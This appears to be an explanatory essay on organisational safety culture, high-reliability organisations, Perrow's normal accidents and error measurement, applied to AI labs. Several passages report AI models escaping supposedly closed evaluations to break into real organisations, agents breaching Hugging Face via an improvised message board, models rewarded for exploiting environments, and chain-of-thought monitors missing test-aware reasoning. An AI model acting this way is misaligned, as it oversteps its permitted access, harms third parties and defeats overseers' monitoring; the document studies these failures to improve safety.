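# Organisational safety culture in AI research teams: how structure, funding and incentives affect engineering reliability

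## Safety culture, reliability and the work of an AI research team

Safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats risk when safety competes with goals such as speed or cost. The idea comes from nuclear power and has spread to aviation, railways, chemical plants and hospitals. It covers who checks whose work, what managers reward, how much time a team has before a deadline, and what happens to someone who points out that something looks wrong. The same questions now arise at frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability.

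Engineers call a system safety-critical when its failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. The software that sets the dose in a radiotherapy machine is one example. A reliable system consistently does what its designers built it to do, but it can still cause harm if they built the wrong thing. A reliable engineering team makes few serious errors and finds the ones it does make before they hurt anyone.

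### Errors and the defences against them

Much of the vocabulary for error comes from the British psychologist James Reason. In *Understanding adverse events*, Reason (1995) separated failures of execution, which he called slips and lapses, from mistakes, in which the plan is wrong. An engineer who means to cut a test machine's internet connection but edits the wrong line has made a slip. If she leaves the connection alone because she believes a contractor has already cut it, she has made a mistake. Reason distinguished both from violations, such as skipping a required check to meet a launch date. He treated errors as problems of information and violations as problems of motivation, which need different remedies. A clearer display may prevent a slip, but it does little to stop people skipping a check when a bonus rewards them for it.

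*Human error* (Reason, 2000), an article for doctors, contrasts two ways of explaining an accident. Investigators can look for the person who blundered and respond with blame, retraining or another written procedure. Or they can assume that people will err even in the best organisations and ask why the defences failed. Reason favoured the second, the system approach, partly because similar mishaps tend to recur whoever is on duty. He also cited a finding that about 90% of quality lapses in aircraft maintenance were blameless. That figure depends on someone's judgement of blame, so it is more useful as an illustration than as a measurement.

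Reason pictured the defences of a hazardous system as slices of Swiss cheese, one behind another. Some slices are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, and others are people or procedures. Every slice has holes, which open, close and move. A hole in one slice usually does no harm because the next slice stops the hazard. An accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment and the hazard passes through.

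The holes come from active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are slips, mistakes and violations by people in direct contact with the system, and they usually weaken the defences only briefly. Latent conditions are weaknesses left by the earlier decisions of designers, managers or people who write procedures, such as too few staff, an alarm that nobody trusts or a rule that nobody can follow in practice. They can lie harmless for years until other failures line up with them. Nobody can predict the next slip, but an organisation can look for latent conditions and remove them in advance, so Reason thought them the better target. He compared active failures to mosquitoes, which keep coming however many people swat, and latent conditions to the swamps where they breed.

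A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, either because one of the defences worked or by luck. Reason argued that unless an organisation analyses these "free lessons" in detail, it cannot know how close it is to an accident until one happens.

The Swiss cheese model has critics as well as admirers. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020) traces the model's development over about ten years, which Reason's collaborator John Wreathall directly influenced, and describes it as a product of particular historical circumstances. One practical limitation is that a drawing of separate slices tends to hide what engineers call common-cause failures, where several checks fail for the same reason. Suppose three checks each miss one error in ten. If they fail independently, one error in a thousand gets past all three. If all three checkers share the same wrong assumption,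 the figure can be close to one in ten.

### Where the term "safety culture" comes from

A reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test on 26 April 1986. That August, Soviet experts described the accident to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, and the agency's panel of safety advisers introduced the term "safety culture" in its report on the meeting. *Measuring Safety Culture Using an Integrative Approach* quotes the panel's call for "a 'nuclear safety culture' in all operating nuclear power plants".

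The panel left the term "safety culture" open to interpretation until 1991, when the IAEA's *Safety Culture* defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that safety issues, as an overriding priority, "receive the attention warranted by their significance". The definition covers both the framework that managers set up and how staff at every level respond to it. The panel expected everyone in the industry to respond to such a description with "But this is what we do already", so it added a long series of questions about visible signs of safety culture that organisations could use to examine themselves.

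The account given in Vienna blamed the operators almost entirely. In 1992 the IAEA published its advisers' revised view, which put far more weight on the reactor's design. The control rods, meant to shut the reactor down, had a graphite section below the part that absorbs neutrons, with a column of water beneath the graphite. When a rod dropped from its highest position, the graphite pushed that water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so an emergency shutdown could begin by speeding up the reaction there. During the test the operators had withdrawn almost all the rods, and when they could not reach the planned power level they changed the procedure on the spot. The advisers were not certain what started the surge, but they thought the rods had probably contributed decisively.

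That is a latent condition meeting an active failure. The flaw had been found at another Soviet plant, Ignalina, in 1983, but nobody corrected it. Some experts regard a 1975 accident at a reactor of the same type in Leningrad as a precursor, but the operators at Chernobyl did not know its causes. The advisers concluded that safety culture was deficient in design, construction and regulation as much as in operation. They still thought the operators had made poor decisions, but found that several acts condemned in 1986 had broken no rule. Reason's article of 2000 still describes operators who violated procedures and switched off one safety system after another, so part of his example needs the 1992 correction.

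One weakness of using the term this way is that almost any failure can be attributed to a poor safety culture afterwards. The advisers made their diagnosis after an explosion, when they already knew what had failed. Researchers have still not agreed on a definition of safety culture.

Safety climate is easier to define than safety culture. It means what employees report in surveys about how much their organisation values safety. The term is also older. *The Relationship Between Safety Climate and Performance in Intensive Care Units* traces it to the psychologist Dov Zohar's 1980 study of safety attitudes in Israeli manufacturing. Climate describes shared perceptions at a particular moment, whereas culture includes the habits and management arrangements that produce those perceptions. Li, Goerlandt and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptualizing the Contextual Dynamics of Safety Climate and Safety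 Culture Research*, compared 1,135 papers with one or both terms in their titles and found that climate research focused more on building and validating questionnaires. They also describe a dispute over how the two relate. Some scholars treat climate as one component of culture. Others hold that top management is responsible for culture, which creates the conditions in which a climate appears. On either view, a survey score is a proxy for safety culture, and an organisation can score well despite a dangerous flaw that no employee knows about.

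### From training to release

Work on a frontier model passes through roughly five overlapping stages, starting with training on a very large body of text and other data. Engineers select and filter the data, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts that data well. One possible error is to include the wrong material, such as honeypots, the staged opportunities to misbehave that labs use to test models. Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, warns in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that training on honeypots, or on examples resembling them, could make a model better at recognising when it is being tested. Its later test results would then make it look better behaved than it is. Training also tends to mask technical faults, so a flawed run can look normal from outside.

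The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL) in task environments, where the model attempts tasks such as fixing a program or operating a simulated desktop. A grader, which may be code or another AI model, scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A faulty grader therefore reinforces the wrong behaviour many thousands of times. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

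A less obvious fault is giving the grader access to a model's chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Developers who want to use this reasoning to spot bad intentions try to keep it from the grader, because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to produce it whatever it is doing. Anthropic disclosed that its reward function had received the CoT in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and that the same error had affected the earlier models Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI has since found the error in some of its own training, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI found it by building an automatic scan and running it over past training.

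Redwood Research suggests that Anthropic could probably have caught its error by reading 100 random samples of what the grader received. If 8% of samples are faulty, the chance that 100 random draws contain none is 0.92 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 4,000. An earlier fault in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than one sample in 10,000, and the same audit would have missed it about 99 times in 100. Both calculations assume that the reader knows what to look for. Redwood speculates that many groups were building environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this fault. It does not treat the episode as typical of Anthropic, whose safety claims at the time did not rely heavily on readable reasoning.

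An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, and it can be set up wrongly. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking exercises in which Claude models were told they had no internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the exercises had left the connection open. In six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, a model reached the internet and broke into a real organisation's systems. Three organisations were affected. Anthropic said that testing every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs live and reading transcripts more thoroughly could have prevented this or made it less likely. In Reason's terms these checks are separate slices, but the shared belief that the network was closed plausibly weakened all of them. A later search found a fourth case, from January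 2026, so the open connection had gone unnoticed for about six months.

Anthropic later tested whether monitors that read the chain of thought would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the one that worried the company most. The model had written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor drew the same conclusion from reading it, so a common-cause failure affected both the model and the defence against it.

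Before customers get a model, staff use it inside the company to write code and run experiments, often as an agent that carries out long tasks with little supervision. Somebody has to watch what agents do on the company's network and decide which alerts justify stopping the work. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents that were moving through its network using an improvised message board. On-call staff investigated and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test, but staff who oversee agents in internal use have to make the same kind of decision every day. A more prominent alert would not necessarily have helped, because staff read the alert and misjudged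 it.

In the last stage, release, staff review the test results, choose safeguards and decide who gets access. A team short of time may approve a model on thin evidence. Anthropic admits that its pre-release auditing gave no warning of misconduct as severe as the incidents revealed. It had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted bounds. The company does not attribute that gap to haste, but it does say that haste affected its first review of the incidents, which it published a week after starting. Speed was defensible here because the affected organisations needed to know. However, the review relied on an AI-driven search that missed the transcripts containing the fourth case. It also judged the incidents closer to operational failures than to faults in the models. Anthropic has since revised that judgement,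 and now finds that the models reasoned with a bias towards carrying on and acted recklessly.

### Errors before release

In many industries, a product can do little harm until customers have it. AI labs could once think of their models in much the same way and treat a bad test result as useful information. That changed when models became able to act on real networks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the July intrusion mainly to an internal-only research model running under reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the safeguards on its released products would have detected the activity as unsafe.

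Anthropic's exercises also ran without the safeguards. Evaluators sensibly remove filters that would keep them from measuring what the underlying model can do, but this is safe only while the containment holds. The awkward result is that the people who know least about a model, because they are still finding out what it can do, work with it under the fewest layers of protection. Anthropic now argues that test environments increasingly need the same standard of security as any other system in which its models run.

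Errors in training and measurement can also outlast the model in which they occur. If a lab uses one model's outputs to begin training the next, the new model may inherit the fault, and a lab that misreads its own tests will make later decisions on false evidence. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports changes at OpenAI since the intrusion. By August 2026 the company was tightening network access and permissions across its research systems and had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. These precautions address hazards in the research itself, before there is any product to sell.

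None of these cases points to a shortage of talent. The labs hire very able people, and Reason observed that the best people often make the worst mistakes. If a team makes *N* serious errors, catches a fraction *c* of them and properly corrects a fraction *r* of those it catches, then *N*(1 − *cr*) remain. A team that makes 100 errors, catches 90% of them and corrects 90% of those is left with 19. An equally able team that catches only half, with the same correction rate, is left with 55. Hiring better engineers mostly reduces *N*, whereas reviewers, deadlines, rewards and the treatment of people who raise concerns can affect all three quantities. Given equally able engineers, which features of the organisation change how many errors they make, catch and correct?

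## How high-reliability organisations avoid accidents

One way to look for those features is to study high-reliability organisations (HROs), which do hazardous, complicated work for years with very few serious accidents. In 1990 Karlene Roberts, one of the founders of the field, proposed counting the times an organisation could have failed catastrophically but did not, and classing it as an HRO if the count runs to tens of thousands.

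### The Berkeley field studies

Roberts, a psychologist, began this work in 1984 at the University of California, Berkeley, with the physicist Gene Rochlin and Todd La Porte, a political scientist who had been a Marine Corps pilot. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* credits La Porte with getting the team aboard two US Navy aircraft carriers. The team also studied air traffic control, nuclear power stations and the electricity grid of Pacific Gas & Electric, a Californian utility.

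Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts based *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) on their observations aboard two aircraft carriers, the USS Carl Vinson and the USS Enterprise. They followed the ships under four captains, from training off California to the South China Sea, and talked with sailors of every rank. They did not compare these ships with carriers that had worse records, and they called their conclusions preliminary.

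Accidents on aircraft carriers have become rare, despite conditions that would seem to make them likely. Many of the crew are about 20 years old. Almost all of them leave within about forty months, and half the officers change every year. No two ships are quite alike, and nobody has written down how all the tasks on any one of them fit together. The US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, according to Flight Safety Australia. Those totals are not adjusted for the number of aircraft or the hours they flew, and the Navy also introduced safer deck layouts and landing aids after the Second World War, so the way carriers are organised explains only part of the fall.

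When an aircraft lands on a carrier, its tailhook catches a cable on the deck, and an engine below deck absorbs the force. Crews must set the engine for the weight of each aircraft. Setting it for too heavy an aircraft can tear the hook out, and setting it for too light an aircraft can let the plane roll off the end of the deck into the sea. A separate team sets each of the four engines by hand, in its own compartment. People in the control tower and the landing signal officer on deck repeat the settings aloud, and as many as a dozen others may be listening. On a busy day the crews make between 600 and 1,000 settings.

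In April 1987 the Enterprise recorded its 250,000th landing, or about a million settings. Its records showed no setting error that had cost an aircraft. Experienced sailors guessed that the whole fleet had made six or seven errors that serious in twenty years, and Rochlin and colleagues put the rate at about one per million settings. If that rate is right and errors are independent, a ship has about a 37% chance of making a million settings without such an error. So the Enterprise's record, though impressive, does not show that it was safer than the rest of the fleet. The record also does not show how well the checks worked, because sailors did not have to report errors that were corrected in time, which leaves the number of errors made and caught unknown.

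### Five principles on a carrier deck

In *Organizing for High Reliability*, Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld (1999) drew five principles from the case studies. They focused less on how an organisation is structured than on what its people notice and do from moment to moment, which they called collective mindfulness. The landing routine illustrates each principle.

Preoccupation with failure means treating small errors and near misses as signs of trouble in the system, even when no harm results. The Navy's written flight procedures are largely a collection of past errors, with rules against actions known to end badly. On deck, people repeat every arresting-gear setting, even for a type of aircraft they have landed hundreds of times. This catches ordinary slips, such as a team setting its engine for the previous aircraft. *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a handout published by Traficom, the Finnish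 transport agency, describes people who assume that each day will be a bad one, but adds that this state of mind is hard to sustain. An organisation can also be preoccupied with failure and still keep poor records. The Navy did not log corrected errors, so a ship could not easily tell whether its teams were making ten a year or a thousand. Rochlin and colleagues also worried about the Navy's "can-do" spirit, because officers were reluctant to admit that a ship was not ready until the situation was already dangerous.

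Under the second principle, reluctance to simplify, people distrust easy explanations and seek out colleagues who see the problem differently. Soviet experts gave one such easy explanation in 1986 when they blamed Chernobyl's operators for the accident. On an aircraft carrier, staff turnover helps people keep re-examining the standard procedures, because young officers arrive with new ideas and old chief petty officers defend what has worked before. The people responsible for maintenance, weapons, training and moving aircraft around the deck argue at length over the next day's flying, and each officer resists demands that would make his own unit unsafe. The argument can expose a landing schedule that looks reasonable to the squadrons but would leave the deck crew with nowhere to put the aircraft.

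In the opening chapter of *Organizing for Reliability*, Roberts suspects that high-reliability organisations (HROs) keep some rules that have lost their purpose. She tells of an inspector who asked about a step in a gun drill that nobody could explain, until a veteran of the First World War recognised that the man was holding the horses, which were no longer there. An outsider may find it hard to tell an obsolete rule from a precaution whose reason people have forgotten, so it is risky either to copy an HRO's procedures wholesale or to remove some of them.

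Sensitivity to operations means keeping track of what is happening now, even when it differs from the plan. During a landing on an aircraft carrier, almost everyone involved talks and listens on several channels at once. The Berkeley researchers at first heard only noise, but came to realise that experienced sailors were listening for departures from the usual pattern and reacted to them almost instantly. For example, someone who hears the weight for one type of aircraft while watching another type approach can object before it lands.

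This depends on knowing what normal sounds like, which takes weeks at sea, and on being able to see the deck. On one new carrier, designers had placed the model used for planning aircraft positions at right angles to the real deck, where it blocked the responsible officer's view from his only window. The first crew could not arrange aircraft effectively. The checks also share a common cause of failure. If the tower misidentifies the incoming aircraft, all four teams can set the same wrong weight, and everyone who repeats it will agree. Rochlin and colleagues noted that the four settings could fail together only through the tower, which had further independent checks for that reason.

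Commitment to resilience is the capacity to contain and recover from the errors that still get through. On aircraft carriers, much of this capacity comes from people being able to do each other's jobs. Most officers and many senior sailors know several tasks besides their own, and units normally work below capacity so that they can take over if another unit fails. If the person checking settings is hurt or called away, somebody nearby can usually step in.

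Managers under pressure to cut spending tend to see this slack as waste. One carrier lost two weeks of its pre-deployment training to save money, so the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise. They passed, but only after the referees adapted the evaluation, and Rochlin and colleagues thought the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher. Because there was no accident, the cut would have looked like a simple saving in the accounts. Spare equipment can also create risks of its own. A carrier takes as many aircraft as possible so that it can absorb losses, but the crowded deck makes every movement more dangerous.

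The last principle is deference to expertise: decisions go to whoever knows most about the problem, regardless of rank. Even the lowest-ranked sailor on a flight deck has the authority and the duty to suspend flight operations without asking a superior. Officers may review and criticise his judgement later, but they will not penalise him for being wrong, and they often congratulate him publicly if he was right. The crew can therefore catch hazards that only one person can see, such as a loose tool in the landing area.

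The authority to stop an operation is most useful where stopping leads to a safe state. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, explain why this authority works so well on an aircraft carrier. An aircraft that does not land can usually fly round again through nearly empty sky, so a sailor needs to know very little to stop a landing safely. At a busy airport, a pilot who abandons a landing may climb towards another aircraft taking off on a crossing runway, and there have been near misses of this kind. Pilots still need the power to abandon a landing, but somebody with a view of the whole airport has to design the runways and procedures that make it safe.

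### Perrow and the limits of good management

The American sociologist Charles Perrow thought that some systems would have serious accidents however well people ran them. He developed the argument after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, where a small local fault and the operators' misunderstanding of the plant's condition quickly led to a crisis. He classified systems by how their parts interact and how tightly they are coupled. Interactions are linear when one event leads to the next in a familiar and visible order. They are complex when parts affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators cannot immediately understand. Coupling is tight when trouble in one part spreads quickly to others, and loose when there is enough slack to intervene.

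| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams | Nuclear power plants, nuclear weapons, aircraft, space missions |
| Loose coupling | Most manufacturing | Universities, research and development firms |

The danger is greatest in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Designers of a complex system cannot foresee every combination of small failures, so some will surprise the operators. Tight coupling leaves the operators too little time to work out what is going on. Adding a safety device may not help, because it is one more part that can interact with the rest, and because people take more risks when they trust a backup. When NASA managers launched the space shuttle Challenger, they relied partly on a backup seal, which failed along with the main one. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the design of the system,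 not because they are frequent. He classed research firms as loosely coupled, but this may no longer be true of a lab whose models act on live networks.

La Porte and Roberts offered their field studies as a reply to Perrow. The organisations they studied seemed complex and tightly coupled but had very few accidents, which suggested that good organisation could overcome the hazard. However, a rare accident can still be inevitable. The sailors estimated that the fleet made a serious arresting-gear error about once every three years. An HRO researcher can point out that this is very low for millions of settings, and Perrow that it is not zero. A wrong setting is also a simple failure with a familiar result. Perrow was concerned with unforeseen combinations of failures, and a good record on arresting gear is weak evidence that an organisation can prevent those.

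Leveson and colleagues observe that commercial aircraft, which Perrow placed in the dangerous corner of his chart, have a remarkably low accident rate, while mining, which he placed lower, has historically been very dangerous. They also object that the chart covers how likely an accident is but not how much harm it would do. A bakery may have complex interactions, for example, but an accident with bread dough would not cause an explosion. Perrow himself acknowledged, in a footnote, that he might have inferred the complexity and coupling of some systems from how often they had accidents. If so, the chart is partly based on the accident rates it is supposed to predict. A fair test would require classifying systems by their designs before looking at their accident records.

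The political scientist Scott Sagan examined the dispute in the case of US nuclear weapons, which have never produced an accidental nuclear explosion. He collected a long series of alarming near misses. Leveson and colleagues note that readers can take these near misses as proof of either luck or strong defences.

The absence of an accidental nuclear explosion is only limited evidence that the risk was low. If the chance of one were 5% a year, the chance of getting through sixty years without one would be 0.95 to the power of 60, or nearly 5%. Sixty years without an explosion therefore make a risk much above 5% a year unlikely, but do little to distinguish a risk of 2% from one of 0.02%. Roberts's test would count every occasion on which someone handled a weapon, which gives a far larger number, but most of those occasions were probably routine and are weak evidence about rare crises. Near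 misses, which Reason calls "free lessons", are better evidence, because a fault that gets past four safeguards out of five is more worrying than one that gets past only one. Sagan's cases are a good reason not to treat the absence of an explosion as proof of safety, though they do not prove that one was inevitable.

### Were the organisations reliable, safe or just well placed?

Leveson and colleagues make the more basic criticism that HRO researchers treat reliability and safety as the same thing. Safety depends on how all the parts of a system work together, so reliable parts do not guarantee it. NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed although its parts worked as specified. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief false signal, as engineers expected. The software's designers had been told that such a signal meant touchdown, so the software switched off the engines too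 early. More reliable legs or software would not have saved the spacecraft. Reactors of the Chernobyl design were also rated as highly reliable, with a calculated average of 10,000 years between failures.

Cross-checking on a carrier has the same gap. If the manual gave the wrong setting for a new aircraft, a dozen people could check the number against the manual and all confirm it. Cross-checking is good at catching people who depart from the specification, but it often misses errors in the specification itself. Leveson and colleagues therefore prefer to remove hazards or simplify designs where possible, and regard backups as among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe.

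They also doubt that the Berkeley team studied systems as difficult as Perrow's. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit the handovers between them and keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake before it becomes dangerous. Engineers deliberately designed this loose coupling into the system. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay landings or divert aircraft in bad weather. Safety conflicts with few of its other goals because its main job is to launch and recover aircraft safely, whereas in wartime it has other priorities.

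La Porte and Paula Consolini had themselves written that HROs work with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations" and with relatively stable technology. Few organisations in competitive industries have either. The researchers also chose organisations for their good records, which excluded any that had the same practices but a bad record, so they could not tell whether the practices had produced the good records.

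The HRO researchers addressed some of this in 1987, when Rochlin and colleagues wrote that air traffic controllers deliberately operate well within the limits of what is possible. The researchers considered carrier flight operations the harder case because carriers worked in the least stable environment of the three organisations they were studying, and they expected the balance between safety and effectiveness to shift in wartime. The Berkeley team and Leveson and colleagues disagree about stability partly because they emphasise different things. The people on a carrier change constantly, as the Berkeley team stressed, while the machinery changes slowly, as Leveson and colleagues stress. A good record under those conditions suggests that an organisation can survive rapid staff turnover, but is much weaker evidence that it can survive rapid changes in technology.

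Rochlin later argued that HROs are distinguished by how they manage hazards, rather than by their error rate. This answers the objection that no organisation is perfectly safe, but it makes the theory harder to test, since an organisation that has a disaster can still claim to have been seeking reliability. Roberts has conceded, more usefully, that the original studies looked at units within larger organisations, and that those units were not necessarily typical. The Enterprise, for example, ran aground on Bishop Rock, off San Diego, around the time it completed a million settings without losing an aircraft to a setting error. Rochlin and colleagues thought that an unusually demanding exercise might have been partly responsible. They also reported Roberts's view that the navigation bridge, which was run more formally and traditionally, would benefit from rules like those that let any sailor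 on the flight deck stop operations. One grounding proves little, but a ship can evidently be very reliable in one department and less so in another.

SUBSAFE, a US Navy submarine programme, is the only organisation Leveson and colleagues found that had clearly succeeded in putting safety first. Its only aims are to keep water out of the hull and to recover if water gets in. In 45 years, the Navy had not lost a submarine in the programme to hull failure. However, this narrow goal rarely conflicts with the mission, because a flooded submarine cannot carry out its mission. Leveson and colleagues admire the programme but warn against copying it unchanged in a different setting.

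### What happened when hospitals adopted the principles

Hospitals are the nearest thing to a test of whether HRO practices work outside the settings where researchers found them. They have many competing goals, their patients differ, and their staff often do not fully know what is wrong. In *High-Reliability Health Care*, Chassin and Loeb (2013) wrote that no hospital had achieved consistent excellence throughout, and proposed a framework for moving towards the safety levels of aviation and nuclear power. Both worked for the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals.

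A typical programme trains staff to prevent errors and managers to lead on safety. Staff hold short daily safety meetings, coach one another and share accounts of errors caught in time. Investigators look harder for the causes of each accident. The main outcome measure is usually the rate of serious safety events, which are departures from accepted practice that seriously harm a patient.

In 2019 the US Department of Veterans Affairs' Evidence Synthesis Program reviewed studies published since 2010 and found evaluations of programmes at seven healthcare organisations, mostly children's hospitals. In the four most comprehensive programmes that reported serious safety events, the rate of these events fell by 55% in two years at a group of eight children's hospitals in Ohio, 83% in two years at Nationwide Children's Hospital, 67% in four years at Cincinnati Children's and 100% in nine years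 at Genesis Health System.

None of the studies behind these striking numbers had a concurrent control group of similar hospitals that carried on as before, so nobody can separate the effect of a programme from other changes at the time, such as the introduction of electronic records and better treatments for particular diseases. All four programmes also used the same consultancy, so its methods may have mattered more than HRO principles in general. Nationwide increased its quality-improvement staff from 8 to 33 and the budget from $690,000 to $3.3 million, which might have brought some benefit whatever theory the new staff followed.

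Chance also makes the results harder to interpret. Cincinnati began with 0.9 serious events per 10,000 adjusted patient days, a measure of how much care a hospital provides. At that rate, a hospital that provided 100,000 such days a year would expect nine serious events, but by luck alone it would have six or fewer in about one year in five, and twelve or more about as often. If managers start a programme after an unusually bad year, the next year will probably look better even if the programme does nothing. A sustained fall of 67% is too large to be explained by luck alone, though luck could account for part of it.

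The reviewers thought the benefit seemed to grow with time, but an 83% fall after two years and a 67% fall after four do not show a clear trend, and other improvements can also accumulate over time. They rated the overall strength of the evidence as low. In the journal version of the review, *Implementing high-reliability organization principles into practice*, Veazie, Peterson and Bourne (2022) called for future studies with concurrent controls. The staff surveys were less encouraging than the accident figures. At Cincinnati, staff reported better feedback about errors but no improvement in how the hospital treated people who made them, and communication became less open.

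In *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff*, Morales, Hilton and colleagues (2026) screened 3,305 search results and found eleven studies that met their criteria. They concluded that HRO practices reduce harm to patients, but they did not assess the quality of the studies, and the results vary with study design. In the largest uncontrolled comparison, which covered 32 children's hospitals from 2012 to 2015, serious safety events fell by 32%, from 0.77 to 0.52 per 10,000 patient days. That is a smaller fall than in any of the four earlier programmes, perhaps because single hospitals are more likely to publish when their results are dramatic.

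*The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions* (Randall, Slovensky and colleagues, 2021) compared children's hospitals at one point in time. The researchers asked 95 hospitals how far they had adopted high-reliability practices, and could use the answers of 25. The overall score had no clear relationship with serious harm. Its odds ratio was 0.91, with an uncertainty range of 0.78 to 1.05, where a figure below 1 means less harm at higher-scoring hospitals. Only the safety-culture part of the score was clearly associated with less harm, with an odds ratio of 0.63 and a range of 0.42 to 0.95. That fits the idea that culture matters more than a checklist of practices. However, the researchers tested several parts of the score on a small, self-selected group, and hospitals with little harm may find it easier to report a good culture.

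The VA has since tried the principles itself in a three-year pilot at one Missouri hospital, described in *A High-Reliability Organization Framework for Health Care* (Sculli, Pendley-Louis and colleagues, 2022). Reports of minor events rose from 241 to 382 for every 10,000 patients, while potentially serious events, in which someone prevented severe harm, fell from 104 to 42. Events that caused death or permanent injury did not change significantly. Morales and colleagues credit the pilot with fewer serious events in their discussion, but the results in their own table do not support that. The rise in minor reports could mean that staff had become more honest or that more was going wrong.

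Sawyer, Thiyarajan and Essen (2024), in *Implementation of a high-reliability organization framework*, compared the first 18 VA facilities to adopt the programme with 121 others. Earlier evaluations had no comparison group. Scores for openness about errors rose by 4.95 points among the early adopters and 3.25 among the others. Teamwork scores rose by 4.87 and 4.41 points, a small difference, and there was no clear difference in trust. The early adopters reported more safety events. Their rate of less severe adverse events rose slightly while the rate elsewhere fell, possibly because staff had become better at noticing and reporting harm. The two groups did not differ significantly in serious safety events.

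This comparison also had limitations. The VA had chosen the 18 facilities partly because they already had better safety performance and more committed leaders, which could have made the programme look more effective than it was or left them less room to improve. The VA was also introducing HRO principles in phases, so some comparison hospitals may have begun to adopt them before the study ended, which would hide a real benefit. Serious events are also rare enough that a study of 18 facilities might not detect a moderate fall. The large falls in earlier studies did not reappear when there was a comparison group, and the clearest gains were in what staff said and reported, but the study does not show that HRO programmes fail to prevent serious harm.

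## How error rates and safety culture are measured

The VA comparison could not settle whether the hospital programme prevented serious harm, partly because serious events were rare. Almost any organisation that tries to measure its safety has the same problem. The rate of serious accidents matters most, but a fairly safe organisation may go years without one. If one company has a serious accident every ten years on average and another has one every five, the first has about a 61% chance of going five years without one and the second about 37%. Five years without an accident is therefore weak evidence that a company is the safer of the two. AI labs also replace their models and training methods every few months, and a good record with the old ones may not carry over.

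### The rule of three

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high a system's failure rate could plausibly be after *n* trials without a failure. If the system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

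A system that has run 300 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate of about 1%. At that rate, 300 clean trials would happen about one time in twenty. Higher rates would make that result even less likely, so statisticians call 1% the upper limit at 95% confidence. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero. To show with the same confidence that a system fails less than once in a million trials, a team needs about three million trials without a failure. The Enterprise's million arresting-gear settings without a lost aircraft are compatible with a rate of three losses per million, three times the rate the sailors' guesses implied for the whole fleet.

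The rule assumes that trials are independent and that the model behaves in them as it would in real use. Running one hacking exercise 300 times is closer to repeating a single trial than to running 300 independent ones, because a flaw in the exercise affects every run. A model that recognises tests and behaves better in them can pass every trial and still fail in real use.

Measured error rates also depend on someone noticing the failures. After its first search missed a break-in, Anthropic widened the search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This is reassuring about break-ins that leave such signs, but Claude did not review the transcripts that the scan excluded.

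The two searches also give very different error rates. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, while seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million. The larger total includes training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking, where a break-in was probably much less likely, so the difference does not show that Anthropic's models became 3,000 times safer. An error rate means little unless its denominator counts occasions when the error could have happened.

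### What organisations count instead

Because serious accidents are rare, organisations count more frequent events and hope that these rise and fall with the risk of one. Software teams, for example, often count the defects that customers find after release. Each defect got past the team's checks, so the count is a reasonable test of those checks, but it falls when fewer people use the product or use it less heavily. The count also comes too late for a lab whose models can cause harm before release, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

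Industrial companies count injuries, which are relatively easy to define and common enough to compare from year to year. But the hazards that usually injure workers, such as ladders and wet floors, differ from those that can destroy a plant. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, a panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. Injury rates would be even less useful at an AI lab, where most staff work at desks.

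Near-miss reports are closer to the hazard, and there are usually more of them. But staff have to notice a near miss and then decide to report it. If a manager sets a target for fewer near misses, the easiest way to meet it is to stop reporting them. Even when staff report honestly, a rise in reports is hard to interpret, as in the VA's Missouri pilot.

Audit findings depend less on what staff volunteer but heavily on the auditor. A thorough auditor may find more faults in a good company than a careless one finds in a bad company. An auditor who mainly checks paperwork can approve a complete set of procedures that nobody follows.

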